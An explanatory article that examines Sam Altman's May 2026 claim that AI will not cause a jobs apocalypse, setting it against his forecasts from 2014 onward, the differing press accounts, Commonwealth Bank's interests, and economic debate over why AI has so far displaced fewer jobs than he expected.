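# Sam Altman's May 2026 claim that AI will not cause a jobs apocalypse

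## What Altman said in Sydney

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 26 May 2026 he told a business conference in Sydney that he did not expect artificial intelligence to cause a "jobs apocalypse", meaning a fast loss of employment across the economy. He added that AI had so far eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected.

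Altman himself had warned about such losses, and other AI developers were still doing so. In the same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale", as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Whether Altman is right depends partly on what he claimed, and reports of his remarks differ on that.

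### The conversation

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, hosted the conference, called Accelerate AI, at Sydney's convention centre. The business news site Capital Brief put the audience at almost 1,000 institutional and business clients. Altman appeared by video link, and the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, questioned him for 45 minutes, according to Capital Brief's *Matt Comyn urges Australia to resolve AI copyright standoff*.

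Altman made three separate claims about jobs, one of them about the past. Reuters, in *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), quoted him as "delighted to be wrong" after expecting "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now". He was saying that AI had eliminated fewer of these jobs than he expected, which leaves open that it had eliminated some. Reuters noted that he cited no jobs numbers, so the Sydney remarks don't show how large his error was.

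He also said he did not think there would be "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies "advocate or talk about". The forecast has no date, and it is consistent with heavy job losses in a few occupations or losses spread over twenty years.

Altman also gave what he called his scorecard, saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" in its technological predictions and "pretty wrong" on the social and economic consequences. His jobs forecast is itself a social and economic prediction, so listeners have little reason to trust his revised view, even though having been too gloomy before gives him a reason to revise it.

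Altman hedged his claim. Recalling critics who accused him of "fear mongering", he told Comyn that he had seen a real risk that deserved discussion, "and it still may". Reuters' quotation stops there, but he seems to have meant that the risk may still materialise. In Commonwealth Bank's report of the session, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he also described economic adoption as "still very early" and warned that it was "psychologically convenient" to pretend that the changes were all far off. In the bank's second summary, *10 big ideas shaping Australia’s AI ambitions from CommBank Accelerate AI* (2026), published a day later, he called the technology "reasonably advanced" but said it was "quite early on the deployment into enterprise".

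If most companies have barely begun to use AI, job losses so far would probably be small whether or not large ones are coming, which makes them weaker evidence about the future. Altman relied on a different explanation, that people care about dealing with other people, which he drew from an experiment in letting AI answer his messages.

Altman made his last qualification when asked whether AI was producing measurable gains in productivity and revenue. He replied that it was all "still very new", and that he would be more concerned if people were asking the same question a year later. That sets a rough deadline of May 2027 for returns on AI spending. He set no deadline for his jobs forecast, though the two are connected, because a company that gets nothing out of AI has little reason to replace staff with it. The productivity gains Altman hopes for would therefore test his jobs forecast more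 severely than it had been tested by May 2026.

### How the remarks were reported

The bank's event page, *Accelerating AI*, lists a video of the session but no transcript. The wording in circulation comes from written accounts, which differ slightly without changing the meaning. Reuters quotes Altman as delighted to be wrong "about this", while the bank has "about that". Morrissey, in *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP, quotes him on companies that "advocate for or talk about" a jobs apocalypse; the Reuters version has no "for".

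What each outlet chose to report matters more. Reuters led with jobs. The bank's main report included the admission about entry-level work and the scorecard but omitted the forecast, and its headline was about the gap between AI and its adoption. AAP built its story around Altman's messages. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive, in *‘Adapt as you go’*, quoted him at length on planning cycles and AI agents but left out his remarks on jobs.

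Several outlets went further than his words. Reuters' opening sentence reported him as saying that AI "would not lead to a global 'jobs apocalypse'", but "global" appears in none of the quotations, and "would not" is firmer than "I don't think". Cyber Daily's headline, *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse* (2026), was also firmer than his words, and the article described the interview as a speech. "Retracts" in the PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*, is only partly accurate, because Altman gave up an expectation about how fast the losses would come but left the risk itself open. Axios described him as "wrong" about projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, but its supporting quotation concerns only how many entry-level jobs had gone by that date. At Fortune, Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back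 their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, discussed the change of tone alongside the share listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* (2026) opened by saying that Altman had "conceded" that some categories of work, including customer support, would largely disappear. That concession would change the meaning of his remarks, but there is no good evidence that he made it in Sydney. The Next Web credited the remarks to Reuters, but the concession does not appear in the Reuters report or in the accounts by AAP and the bank. Further down, The Next Web attributed the phrase "totally, totally gone", about customer service jobs, to statements Altman had made over the previous year. News reports leave out much of a 45-minute conversation, so he may have repeated his earlier prediction that most customer support work would end.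 More likely, The Next Web added that prediction to its account of the Sydney remarks.

### The host's interest

Comyn was interviewing the head of a company that supplies his bank. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced a multi-year partnership that made it OpenAI's strategic banking partner in Australia, with engineers from both companies working together on fraud detection and customer service. By December the bank was rolling out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, to nearly 50,000 employees, according to OpenAI's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia builds AI fluency at scale* (2025). That month the two companies also agreed to develop AI training for small businesses, a million of which are customers of the bank, according to the bank's *CommBank launches national AI, cybersecurity and digital capability initiative* (2025).

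The bank's stake is in AI generally more than in OpenAI alone. When it held a second Accelerate AI event in November 2026, Comyn's guest was Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. The audience in May was mostly clients whom the bank wanted to convince that it led in the technology. None of the written accounts records Comyn asking for figures behind the jobs forecast.

Comyn told the conference that he had noticed more uncertainty and anxiety among staff, and he called concerns about the technology "very understandable", Morrissey reported. Staff had reason to worry. In 2025 the bank reversed a plan to cut 45 customer service roles after admitting that it had misjudged whether it needed them, according to HRD's *CBA chief Matt Comyn warns against 'false reassurance' on AI job losses*. In February 2026 it announced 300 redundancies, which had no specific link to AI, according to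 *Commonwealth Bank Australia cuts 300 jobs* in South Western Times.

Comyn gave his employees a much less optimistic message than Altman's. In *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, first published in the Australian Financial Review, Comyn (2026) wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work and that some roles would "reduce in number" while others grew. He thought an employer of that size had a responsibility "to avoid false reassurance". He expected some careers to "steepen" as people used AI to take on complex work sooner, but admitted that nobody knows how work will change over even the next three years. He was also wary of blaming AI for everything, because companies' talk of AI mixes real automation with weak business conditions, earlier hiring decisions and attempts to force change by cutting staff first.

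The public relations agency Cognito, in *Below the Fold* (2026), saw a sharp contrast between Comyn telling his staff to brace for job losses and Altman taking back years of warnings. Another speaker that day, Paul Bassat, a co-founder of the investment firm Square Peg, also expected job losses. He argued that Australia needed more start-ups given "a lot of jobs disappearing because of efficiency".

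### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Comyn's warning and Altman's forecast can both be true, because a bank can shrink some of its teams while total employment in the economy holds up. The difference between a task and a job helps explain how. A job is a bundle of tasks with a person responsible for them, and each task is a single activity, such as checking a customer's identity documents.

Under the A$90 million programme it set out in *Future workforce* (2026), Commonwealth Bank is breaking its roles down into core tasks, identifying the skills each task requires and showing employees which other roles use the same skills. In *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (2026), the business adviser Mark Neely praised the exercise, arguing that AI "automates tasks, not roles", so almost no job disappears entirely.

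That is right, but less reassuring than it seems. Suppose ten people process loan applications, and AI takes over tasks that fill 40 per cent of each person's week. AI has not taken over anyone's whole job, but six people could now do the remaining work. The bank might cut four jobs. It might keep all ten people and have them examine difficult applications more carefully. Or it might process loans more cheaply, attract more borrowers and still need all ten. Cutting the four jobs would be displacement, which means people lose work because a machine now does it.

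Researchers most often study this by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or, in some versions, that people already use AI to do. If an occupation has twenty tasks and AI can do twelve, its exposure on a simple count is 60 per cent. Researchers can then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, since the loan processors have the same score whether the bank dismisses four of them or none.

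The bank's staff face this limit. According to Neely, the platform where employees look up their roles draws on industry and technology trends and explicitly does not predict what will happen to any individual role. Neely said the bank keeps a more precise version for its own planning. An employee can therefore learn that AI could do much of their job without learning whether the bank intends to keep that job.

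### Employment, unemployment and hiring

Arguments about AI often use three labour statistics, which can move in different directions. Employment is the number of people who have jobs. Official unemployment figures count only people who have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. The unemployment rate is their share of everyone who is working or looking for work. Hiring is the number of people who start a job in a given period.

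Suppose a company has 1,000 office staff, of whom 150 leave each year, and it normally hires 150 replacements. If it hires only 75, it ends the year with 925 people without dismissing anyone. If only 75 people leave as well, the headcount stays at 1,000 even though hiring has halved. Existing staff would notice little, but people looking for a first job would find half as many openings.

The unemployment rate may not show such a change either. A graduate who can't find an office job counts as unemployed if they keep looking, as employed if they take work in a café, and as neither if they return to full-time study without looking for work. If 94 people have jobs and 6 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 6 per cent. If two of the workers then lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, employment falls by about 2 per cent, but the unemployment rate rises only to 6.1 per cent.

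The kind of jobs apocalypse Altman's forecast refers to would eventually show up in total employment. Damage to entry-level work could show up in hiring much earlier, mostly among young people. When Altman spoke of jobs "being eliminated", he could have meant both junior analysts being dismissed and posts never being advertised, but a count of layoffs would include only the dismissals.

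## Altman's forecasts about jobs before and after May 2026

Altman said in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs "by now", but an earlier forecast to that effect is hard to find. In his best-known essays and interviews since 2014, he gave no number or date for such losses. In most of them, he predicted both that technology would end many existing jobs and that people would find new ones. He sometimes emphasized the losses and sometimes the new jobs, so journalists could later quote him as a pessimist or an optimist.

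### Before ChatGPT

In January 2014, the year before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman told readers of his blog post *Technology and wealth inequality* to assume that computers would replace "effectively all manufacturing" and most rote work of any kind. He expected many minimum-wage jobs to go too. He wrote that "a new idle class", a phrase commentators later picked out, would appear only if society could not find a new kind of work for billions of people. Governments would then have to give those people money. He estimated that paying every American adult $15,000 a year would cost about $3.5 trillion, a little over a fifth of GDP.

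In the same post, Altman gave reasons for optimism. He argued that workers who lost manual jobs to the steam engine found other things to do, as did workers displaced by factories. He thought this time there might be many more programmers and start-ups. But he added that "all bets are off" if "really great AI" came along.

By 2021 Altman was running a company that was trying to build such AI, and he sounded much surer. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, his bleakest essay about the market value of work, he predicted that "the price of many kinds of labor" would fall toward zero once sufficiently powerful AI "joins the workforce". He reasoned that labour is the main cost at many stages of production. If robots build a house from materials that other robots have mined and refined, the house costs little more than hiring the robots. That is good for anyone buying a house, but people who live by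 selling their labour would earn almost nothing for it. Altman therefore wanted to tax companies and land and share out the proceeds, and he warned that most people would end up worse off if policy did not change.

Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, work on assembly lines within ten, and do "almost everything" in later decades. A member of the business forum Indie Hackers shared the essay on 17 March 2021, so the five-year forecasts fell due about two months before the Sydney conference. They came true, since people were using ChatGPT for both purposes by then. This is little evidence of how many lawyers or doctors would lose work, and Altman had not given a number.

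### New jobs for old

Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’* that Altman spoke about jobs at an event in India in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman said that current systems were bad at doing whole jobs but "very good at doing tasks". He expected programmers to manage teams of AI systems that worked like very junior developers, handling one-minute tasks at first, then ten-minute tasks, then hour-long ones. He accepted that some jobs would go and said that new and better ones would replace them, though nobody could yet imagine what they were. He thought society could adapt to almost any change in the labour market over two generations, but worried that AI might not allow that long.

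He was blunter in The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, which quotes him as saying that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop". He was criticising people in his own industry who pretended that AI would only ever assist workers. His forecast was almost certain to come true, because every economy loses some jobs every year and he named no occupation, number or date. He again expected far better jobs to follow. He also suspected that people would always prefer a human for some kinds of work, such as teaching, though his interviewer found this hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AI tutors.

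In September 2024, twenty months before his Sydney remarks, Altman published an essay called "The Intelligence Age" (Altman, 2024). He expected significant effects on labour markets in the coming years, both good and bad. But in a passage quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that most jobs would change "more slowly than most people think" and that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

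Altman still held that view in early 2025, saying in a January interview, "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). In *Three Observations*, published that February, he asked readers to imagine an AI software engineer that could do most of what a person with a few years' experience can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asked them to imagine a million of these "relatively junior" virtual co-workers, and more in every field of knowledge work.

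Altman did not present that as a warning to young office workers, though they could easily read it as one, since junior staff do much of the work he was describing. He wrote that people would find new things to do, which might not look much like today's jobs, and that 2025 would feel mostly like 2024. But he feared that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", which might require early intervention.

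### What he said about entry-level work in June 2025

Fortune later treated June 2025 as the starting point of Altman's supposed reversal. Early that month, he said that AI could already do work equal to that of an entry-level employee. Fore (2025) reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*. Altman was describing what AI could do and did not say how many junior employees companies would hire.

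In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from the same month, Altman listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the "very hard parts" of what was coming. But he also expected the world to grow richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford, and a new social contract to emerge gradually over a few decades. He wrote that people also had a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. Some readers found the essay reassuring. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, for example, contrasted it with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast of 20 per cent unemployment.

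Altman then went on Uncapped, a podcast hosted by his brother Jack. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*, quoted him as saying that "a lot of jobs will go away" and many more would "change dramatically". He said people had always been good at finding new ways to be useful to each other or to compete for status, and he did not believe that this "ever runs out". He said future jobs would sound "sillier and sillier" to people today, and pointed to podcasting, which had grown enormously in a decade.

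Altman gave his fullest answer on entry-level jobs late in the month, at a live recording of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in San Francisco. The hosts asked him and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, whether they agreed with Amodei that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Lightcap said no, arguing that OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had not yet seen them replace entry-level workers wholesale. In his experience, companies worried more about people who had done a routine job for thirty years and would not adopt the new tools.

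Altman conceded more than Lightcap did. He said that whole categories of jobs might disappear, that the pain would be real, and that the change would probably come faster than earlier technological changes. But he thought society had too much inertia to lose half its jobs in a few years, even if the technology were ready. He also expected entry-level workers to do best, because they were the most fluent with AI. Casey Newton, one of the hosts, wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that the two men believed technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting.

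This is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Comyn eleven months later, and nothing he said in Sydney settles why. He may have formed his gloomier expectation after June 2025, as AI agents improved, or he may have held it all along and kept it from the audience. His expectation may also have been modest. Someone who expected 5 per cent of entry-level jobs to go within a year could sincerely reject a forecast that half would go within five, and could still be "delighted to be wrong" when fewer went than expected.

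### From customer support to the GPU

In July 2025, Altman told financial leaders in Washington that some areas of work were "totally, totally gone", referring to customer support. It is the remark reporters have quoted most often since. Picciano (2025), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warn AI will wipe out jobs!*, thought it darker than Amodei's warnings. Altman also said in the speech that "entirely new classes of jobs" would come, and Fortune (2025) reported that he compared worries about AI to earlier ones about calculators and Google, which had freed people to work on higher-level skills.

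Customer support is the clearest example of an occupation Altman named, but he did not make clear whether he meant that AI could already do the work or that the jobs would soon end. The difference matters to employers such as Commonwealth Bank, which had to reverse its customer service cuts that year.

Altman was optimistic again in August. According to Fortune (2025), he acknowledged other people's predictions that AI would replace half of the entry-level white-collar workforce in as little as five years, but he thought young people would adapt best. He suggested that a student leaving college in 2035 might explore the solar system in a spaceship, in a new and very well-paid job. He also said that the world even ten years ahead was "very hard to imagine", so this example deserves little weight as a forecast. In December he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried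 him. He said jobs might start to change "pretty fast", though people would work out new ones (Fortune, 2025).

Altman's tone was darker in early 2026. In February he commented on AI washing, in which companies blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. In March he said that capitalism had always depended on something of a balance of power between labour and capital. He said this would change if it became hard "in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that he admitted he did not know what to do about it and thought nobody else did. He expected a painful adjustment over the next few years but was not gloomy about the long run.

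Altman set no date for the condition he described in his "GPU" remark. He did give a timeframe when he predicted a few years of pain, less than three months before Sydney.

### Reversal or evolution

Several journalists thought Altman had reversed his position. Rogelberg, writing for Fortune (2026), called the Sydney remarks "a reversal from his June 2025 warnings" about entry-level roles. In TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Schneid (2026) wrote that Altman "appears to have changed his tune". The economics blogger Noah Smith saw "more evolution than revolution" in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. Smith was writing about other recent statements, in which Altman had denied that the purpose of AI was to take people's jobs and had called AI chief executives "tone-deaf" for predicting that it would. But his argument covers Altman's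 whole record, so it also applies to the Sydney remarks.

A forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will end jobs or about how many it will eventually end, and the difference matters a great deal to workers. Suppose that in 2025 someone expects AI to end a tenth of junior accounting jobs within a year and half of them eventually, but a year later only one in fifty has gone. The forecaster might still expect half to go, only later. Or they might conclude that clients insist on dealing with a person and that AI will never end more than a tenth of the jobs.

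A reversal also requires an earlier commitment, and Altman had made few that anyone could test.

| Date | Altman's prediction | Deadline | Could it be tested by May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Computers replace nearly all manufacturing and most rote work | None | No |
| March 2021 | AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2026 | Yes, and it came true |
| March 2021 | The price of many kinds of labour falls toward zero | None; depends on "sufficiently powerful" AI | No |
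| June 2023 | Some jobs go and better ones replace them | None | No |
| September 2024 | Most jobs change more slowly than most people think | None | No; he did not say what most people think |
| June 2025 | Society will not lose half its jobs in a few years | About 2030, on Amodei's timetable | Not yet |
| June 2025 | Entry-level workers do best | None | Partly, from data on young workers |
| July 2025 | Customer support is "totally, totally gone" | None | Partly, from employment in the occupation |
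| March 2026 | A painful adjustment | The next few years | Not yet |

Altman said in Sydney that he had predicted technology well and economic effects badly. The prediction that had come true by May 2026 was about technology, which helps to explain this assessment. Outsiders can confirm that he did well on technology, but they mostly have to take his word that he did badly on economic effects.

Smith has the stronger argument about Altman's long-run forecasts. From 2023 onwards, Altman consistently predicted that many occupations would disappear and that people would find other things to do. Smith even makes Altman's early view sound gloomier than it was. He cites the "idle class" as a sign that Altman once shared the common view that AI would make most people obsolete, but the 2014 post treated such a class as one possibility and gave historical reasons to hope for better. The 2021 essay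 is the outlier among Altman's forecasts. If Altman changed his mind about AI's long-run effect on work, he had done so by 2023.

Schneid's own evidence also doesn't show Altman clearly predicting a jobs apocalypse. She lists three of his earlier claims: that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today", that entire categories would be "totally, totally gone", and that the people affected would "find all sorts of new things to do". The first claim sounds like an apocalypse on its own, but the third tempers it, and none of the three specifies how fast the change would happen.

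Altman's own remarks make a stronger case for a reversal on timing. He told Comyn that his "intuitions were just off" and that he now better understood why the losses had not come, according to PYMNTS. In March he expected a few painful years, and in May he was pleased by how little had happened, so he had become less worried about the near future. But he also said in Sydney that the risk might still materialise, so he had lowered his confidence in the March forecast without withdrawing it.

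His new understanding could in principle have changed his long-run forecast too. If people will always want to deal with other people, some work is safe for good. But Altman had already made that point about teachers in 2023 and about people in general in June 2025, so it can't explain much of a change in 2026. OpenAI hadn't changed its aim either. Smith notes that its mission statement still defines artificial general intelligence, the technology it is trying to build, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

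The Next Web reported that Altman repeated his customer support prediction in Sydney, and a second account gives this some support. In *Sam Altman backtracks on AI job apocalypse predictions*, a summary of a news report by Kruger says Altman still believes such categories could vanish, though he no longer predicts an apocalypse. The summary doesn't quote him on this and is muddled elsewhere, apparently mistaking OpenAI for an Australian company. Still, two accounts now attribute the belief to him, which makes it more likely that he restated it at the conference.

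"Evolution" therefore describes the change in Altman's public position better than "reversal" does. Calling it a reversal would be fair only if he had privately expected far heavier job losses than he ever predicted in public, and he has not said how large he expected the losses to be.

### Since Sydney

Altman went further in July 2026, writing in a post that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had removed so far. "This is not what I expected," he added in the post, which The Decoder quoted in *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*.

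In May he had said only that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he expected. That would be true if he had expected AI to eliminate 200,000 jobs and it had eliminated 100,000 and created none. For the July claim to be true in that example, AI would also have to have created more than 100,000 jobs. The July claim could still be true if many people lost their jobs to AI, because the new jobs could have gone to other people. To check it, an economist would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and Altman's "pretty sure" suggests an impression more than a calculation.

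This was a bigger departure from his record than anything he said in Sydney. Until then he had usually described the losses as the immediate problem and the new jobs as something people would work out in time. Now he believed that the new jobs had already outnumbered the losses. The Decoder presented this as a revised forecast, but the claim includes the words "so far", so it covers only the past and would still be true if AI began to destroy more jobs than it created the following year.

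Later that month, he predicted on the podcast Relentless that AI would not shorten the working week. He said technology had long failed to bring the leisure people were promised, and he did not expect AI to be different. *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted him as expecting people to be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be" after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He predicted that they would complain about it but secretly be happy.

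On this point, Altman's long-run forecast has changed. In 2014 he took the possibility of a permanently idle class seriously enough to work out what it would cost to support one. In February 2025 he could still imagine people having "much more time to enjoy with our families". By July 2026 he expected people to be short of time. Like most of his forecasts about work, this one has no date. It also doesn't cover pay, and people can be very busy in jobs that pay badly.

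In October 2026, Altman returned to his earlier mix of predictions. He told Stanford's business school that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, faster and more cheaply than people, and would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them now. He again thought this would take longer than many expected. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) focused on young people in general, but Altman's complaint was about business students, who he thought always wanted to do "the thing that was cool five years ago". He advised them to try something new because "the playing field is most open" in a time of great change.

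In Altman's view, times when "the ground is shaking the most" tend to favour people of high potential who bring drive, ideas and fresh skills. This is much narrower than his claim on Hard Fork that entry-level workers as a group would do best, which he did not repeat. It leaves out graduates of average ability who were hoping for an ordinary office job.

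## Altman's explanation for the missing job losses

Altman has given three reasons why AI eliminated fewer office jobs than he expected. In Sydney he stressed that people want to deal with other people. Six days later, on American television, he said he had underestimated how uneven AI models' abilities would be. He also said, briefly in Sydney and at more length in August, that companies were slow to adopt the technology.

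These reasons lead to different forecasts. If people will always want to deal with other people, some jobs are safe however good AI becomes. Uneven model abilities and slow adoption would only delay the losses.

### The human part of work

Altman's evidence came from letting AI answer his own email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with replies identified as coming from "Sam's AI". Morrissey reported that he found this "surprisingly dehumanising to watch" and soon went back to answering people himself. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, wrote that the automatic replies convinced Altman that he had underestimated the "human part" of employment. Altman told Comyn that messages take up "a huge amount of my time", and he could not imagine handing them to AI "anytime soon", according to Willing (2026), in *Sam Altman Softens Stance on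 AI Replacing Jobs*.

One merit of the story as evidence is that Altman's objection had little to do with the quality of the replies, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, so a better model would not have removed it. When a company gives up on a chatbot, by contrast, outsiders usually can't tell whether customers disliked dealing with a machine or the machine gave bad answers. For example, ITPro's *‘The jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought’* cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which half of companies expected to scale back their plans to replace customer service staff with AI. Complaints about automated service had been rising, but better chatbots might end them.

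The experiment is still weak evidence about junior office work. People write to Altman because they want his attention or his decision, and a reply from software gives them neither. When a junior employee matches invoices to payments, people want the matching done correctly, and hardly anyone wants that employee's attention. The experiment also showed only how the sender felt, and Altman did not say whether the recipients minded.

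Altman expected companies to find a way round the problem. Willing reported that Altman told Comyn AI agents would eventually reach the same systems and data as staff through a separate channel. An agent could then get a sales figure directly from a database without anyone receiving a dehumanising message asking for it, and the colleague who used to look it up would have less to do.

He made a better argument for office work in July, on the podcast Invest Like the Best. He said people don't really want an AI chief executive, because they want to know who makes a company's decisions and whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nine months earlier he had said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026). Accountability can protect a job even if nobody enjoys the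 human contact. A client may never meet the accountant who signs off the books but can still sue them for errors. However, this mainly protects the person who signs, and an accounting firm that needs a responsible partner for every client may still need fewer trainees.

The economist Alex Imas has built a much fuller theory on the preference for people. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that even if machines could make almost everything people now make, there would still be plenty of work in what he calls the relational sector. He defined this sector on the Dwarkesh podcast as goods and services whose value lies partly in a person's involvement.

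Imas argues that when automation makes standard goods cheaper, people are in effect richer, and they don't spend the extra money in the same proportions as before. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2 per cent are now, because people can eat only so much and spent their gains on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors. He expects the next shift to favour teachers, nurses, therapists, personal chefs and live performers.

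Imas thinks this demand will be hard to satisfy because people want some things more when others can't have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that some people, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. When he and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, exclusivity raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent but AI-generated prints by only 21 per cent. He concludes that people see anything AI has helped to make as easy to reproduce.

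The experiments are better evidence about art than about childcare, because parents value a good nursery teacher whether or not other families can have one. For care, education and hospitality, Imas relies more on household spending. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. By his count, nearly 50 million Americans already work in the more relational categories.

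Altman's main business example, Starbucks, is harder to interpret. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its cafés with fewer workers, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the ceramic cups and seats rather than from human contact. Starbucks also told Fortune (2026) that it would expand its use of AI where the technology helped staff to "deepen customer connection" and drop it where it did not.

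The economist Philip Trammell disputes what Imas infers from rich households. In a reply beneath Imas's essay, he argued that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performance since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI should speed up invention, so a billionaire's spending today is a poor guide to how ordinary people would spend the same wealth in a future with many more products.

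Imas accepts that workers' share of national income may fall, but he expects it to remain substantial. Trammell's objection counts against that expectation, but neither can settle the question with existing data because AI has not yet transformed the economy.

Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion that he had seen passengers pay extra for Waymo, a driverless taxi service, to avoid dealing with a human driver. He suspected that people who grow up with AI tutors and chatbot companions will care less about the human touch.

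Altman was explaining why automation had removed so few jobs by May 2026. Imas's theory does little to explain that, even if he is right about the future, because the shift he describes begins after automation has made people much richer. The shift also protects jobs such as nursing and cooking rather than entry-level office work. A graduate who can't become a junior analyst might find a job in hospitality, but the analyst job would still be gone.

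### Uneven capability

Altman gave his second explanation on 1 June 2026, in an interview with David Faber for CNBC (2026). Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* quotes him as saying, "I think I underestimated how jagged these models are going to be." A jagged model does some hard tasks very well but fails at others that people find easy. Altman said AI did some things "incredibly well" but was bad at supervising long, complex tasks. The main accounts of the Sydney session do not quote him making this argument.

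The general pattern can't have surprised Altman. By June 2023 he was already saying that AI was good at tasks and bad at whole jobs, and Fortune (2023) reported that he thought it was more likely, for the time being, to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them. He probably underestimated how long this weakness would last as the models improved. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had outperformed professionals in 44 occupations, but a model can beat professionals at many of their tasks and still be unable to do their jobs. Altman conceded on CNBC that the company could have worded the claim more clearly.

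Suppose a junior analyst's report takes ten linked steps, and AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. About four in ten reports will contain a mistake, and someone has to check every report because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

The employer may still need fewer people than before. Suppose a person needs ten hours to write a report and two hours to check one. Writing ten reports without AI takes 100 hours. With AI, checking all ten takes 20 hours and rewriting the four bad ones takes 40, so the total is 60. If AI's accuracy on each step then rises by four percentage points, to 99 per cent, it gets about nine reports in ten entirely right and the total halves to about 30 hours.

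The assumption that errors are independent probably makes AI look worse than it is. If a model fails mainly on unusual cases, its mistakes will cluster in a few reports, so more reports will be flawless. A model that can correct its own errors before handing over the work will also do better than calculated.

Checking a draft is also a different job from writing one, and it tends to suit experienced staff. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had predicted that AI would replace almost half of American white-collar workers. The company later hired several hundred engineers because it needed deep technical expertise to check the quality of its automated tools, according to another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). The hiring supports Altman's explanation for experienced engineers, but it offers little reassurance to beginners, who used to learn by doing the routine work that AI now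 does first.

### Slow adoption and high costs

In Sydney, Altman contrasted "incredibly smart models" with an economy that had barely started to use them. He expanded on this in August, telling the podcaster David Senra that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away". He said he was wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia" (Windows Central, *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). People kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

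In August, Altman used himself as an example, saying that although he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes text and keeps to-do lists as he has for twenty years. Describing the way he handles email as an old habit complicates the explanation he gave in Sydney in May, when he said he had gone back to answering messages himself because of how much people care about each other. Both explanations may be true, but a habit can fade in a way that a deep preference for people would not.

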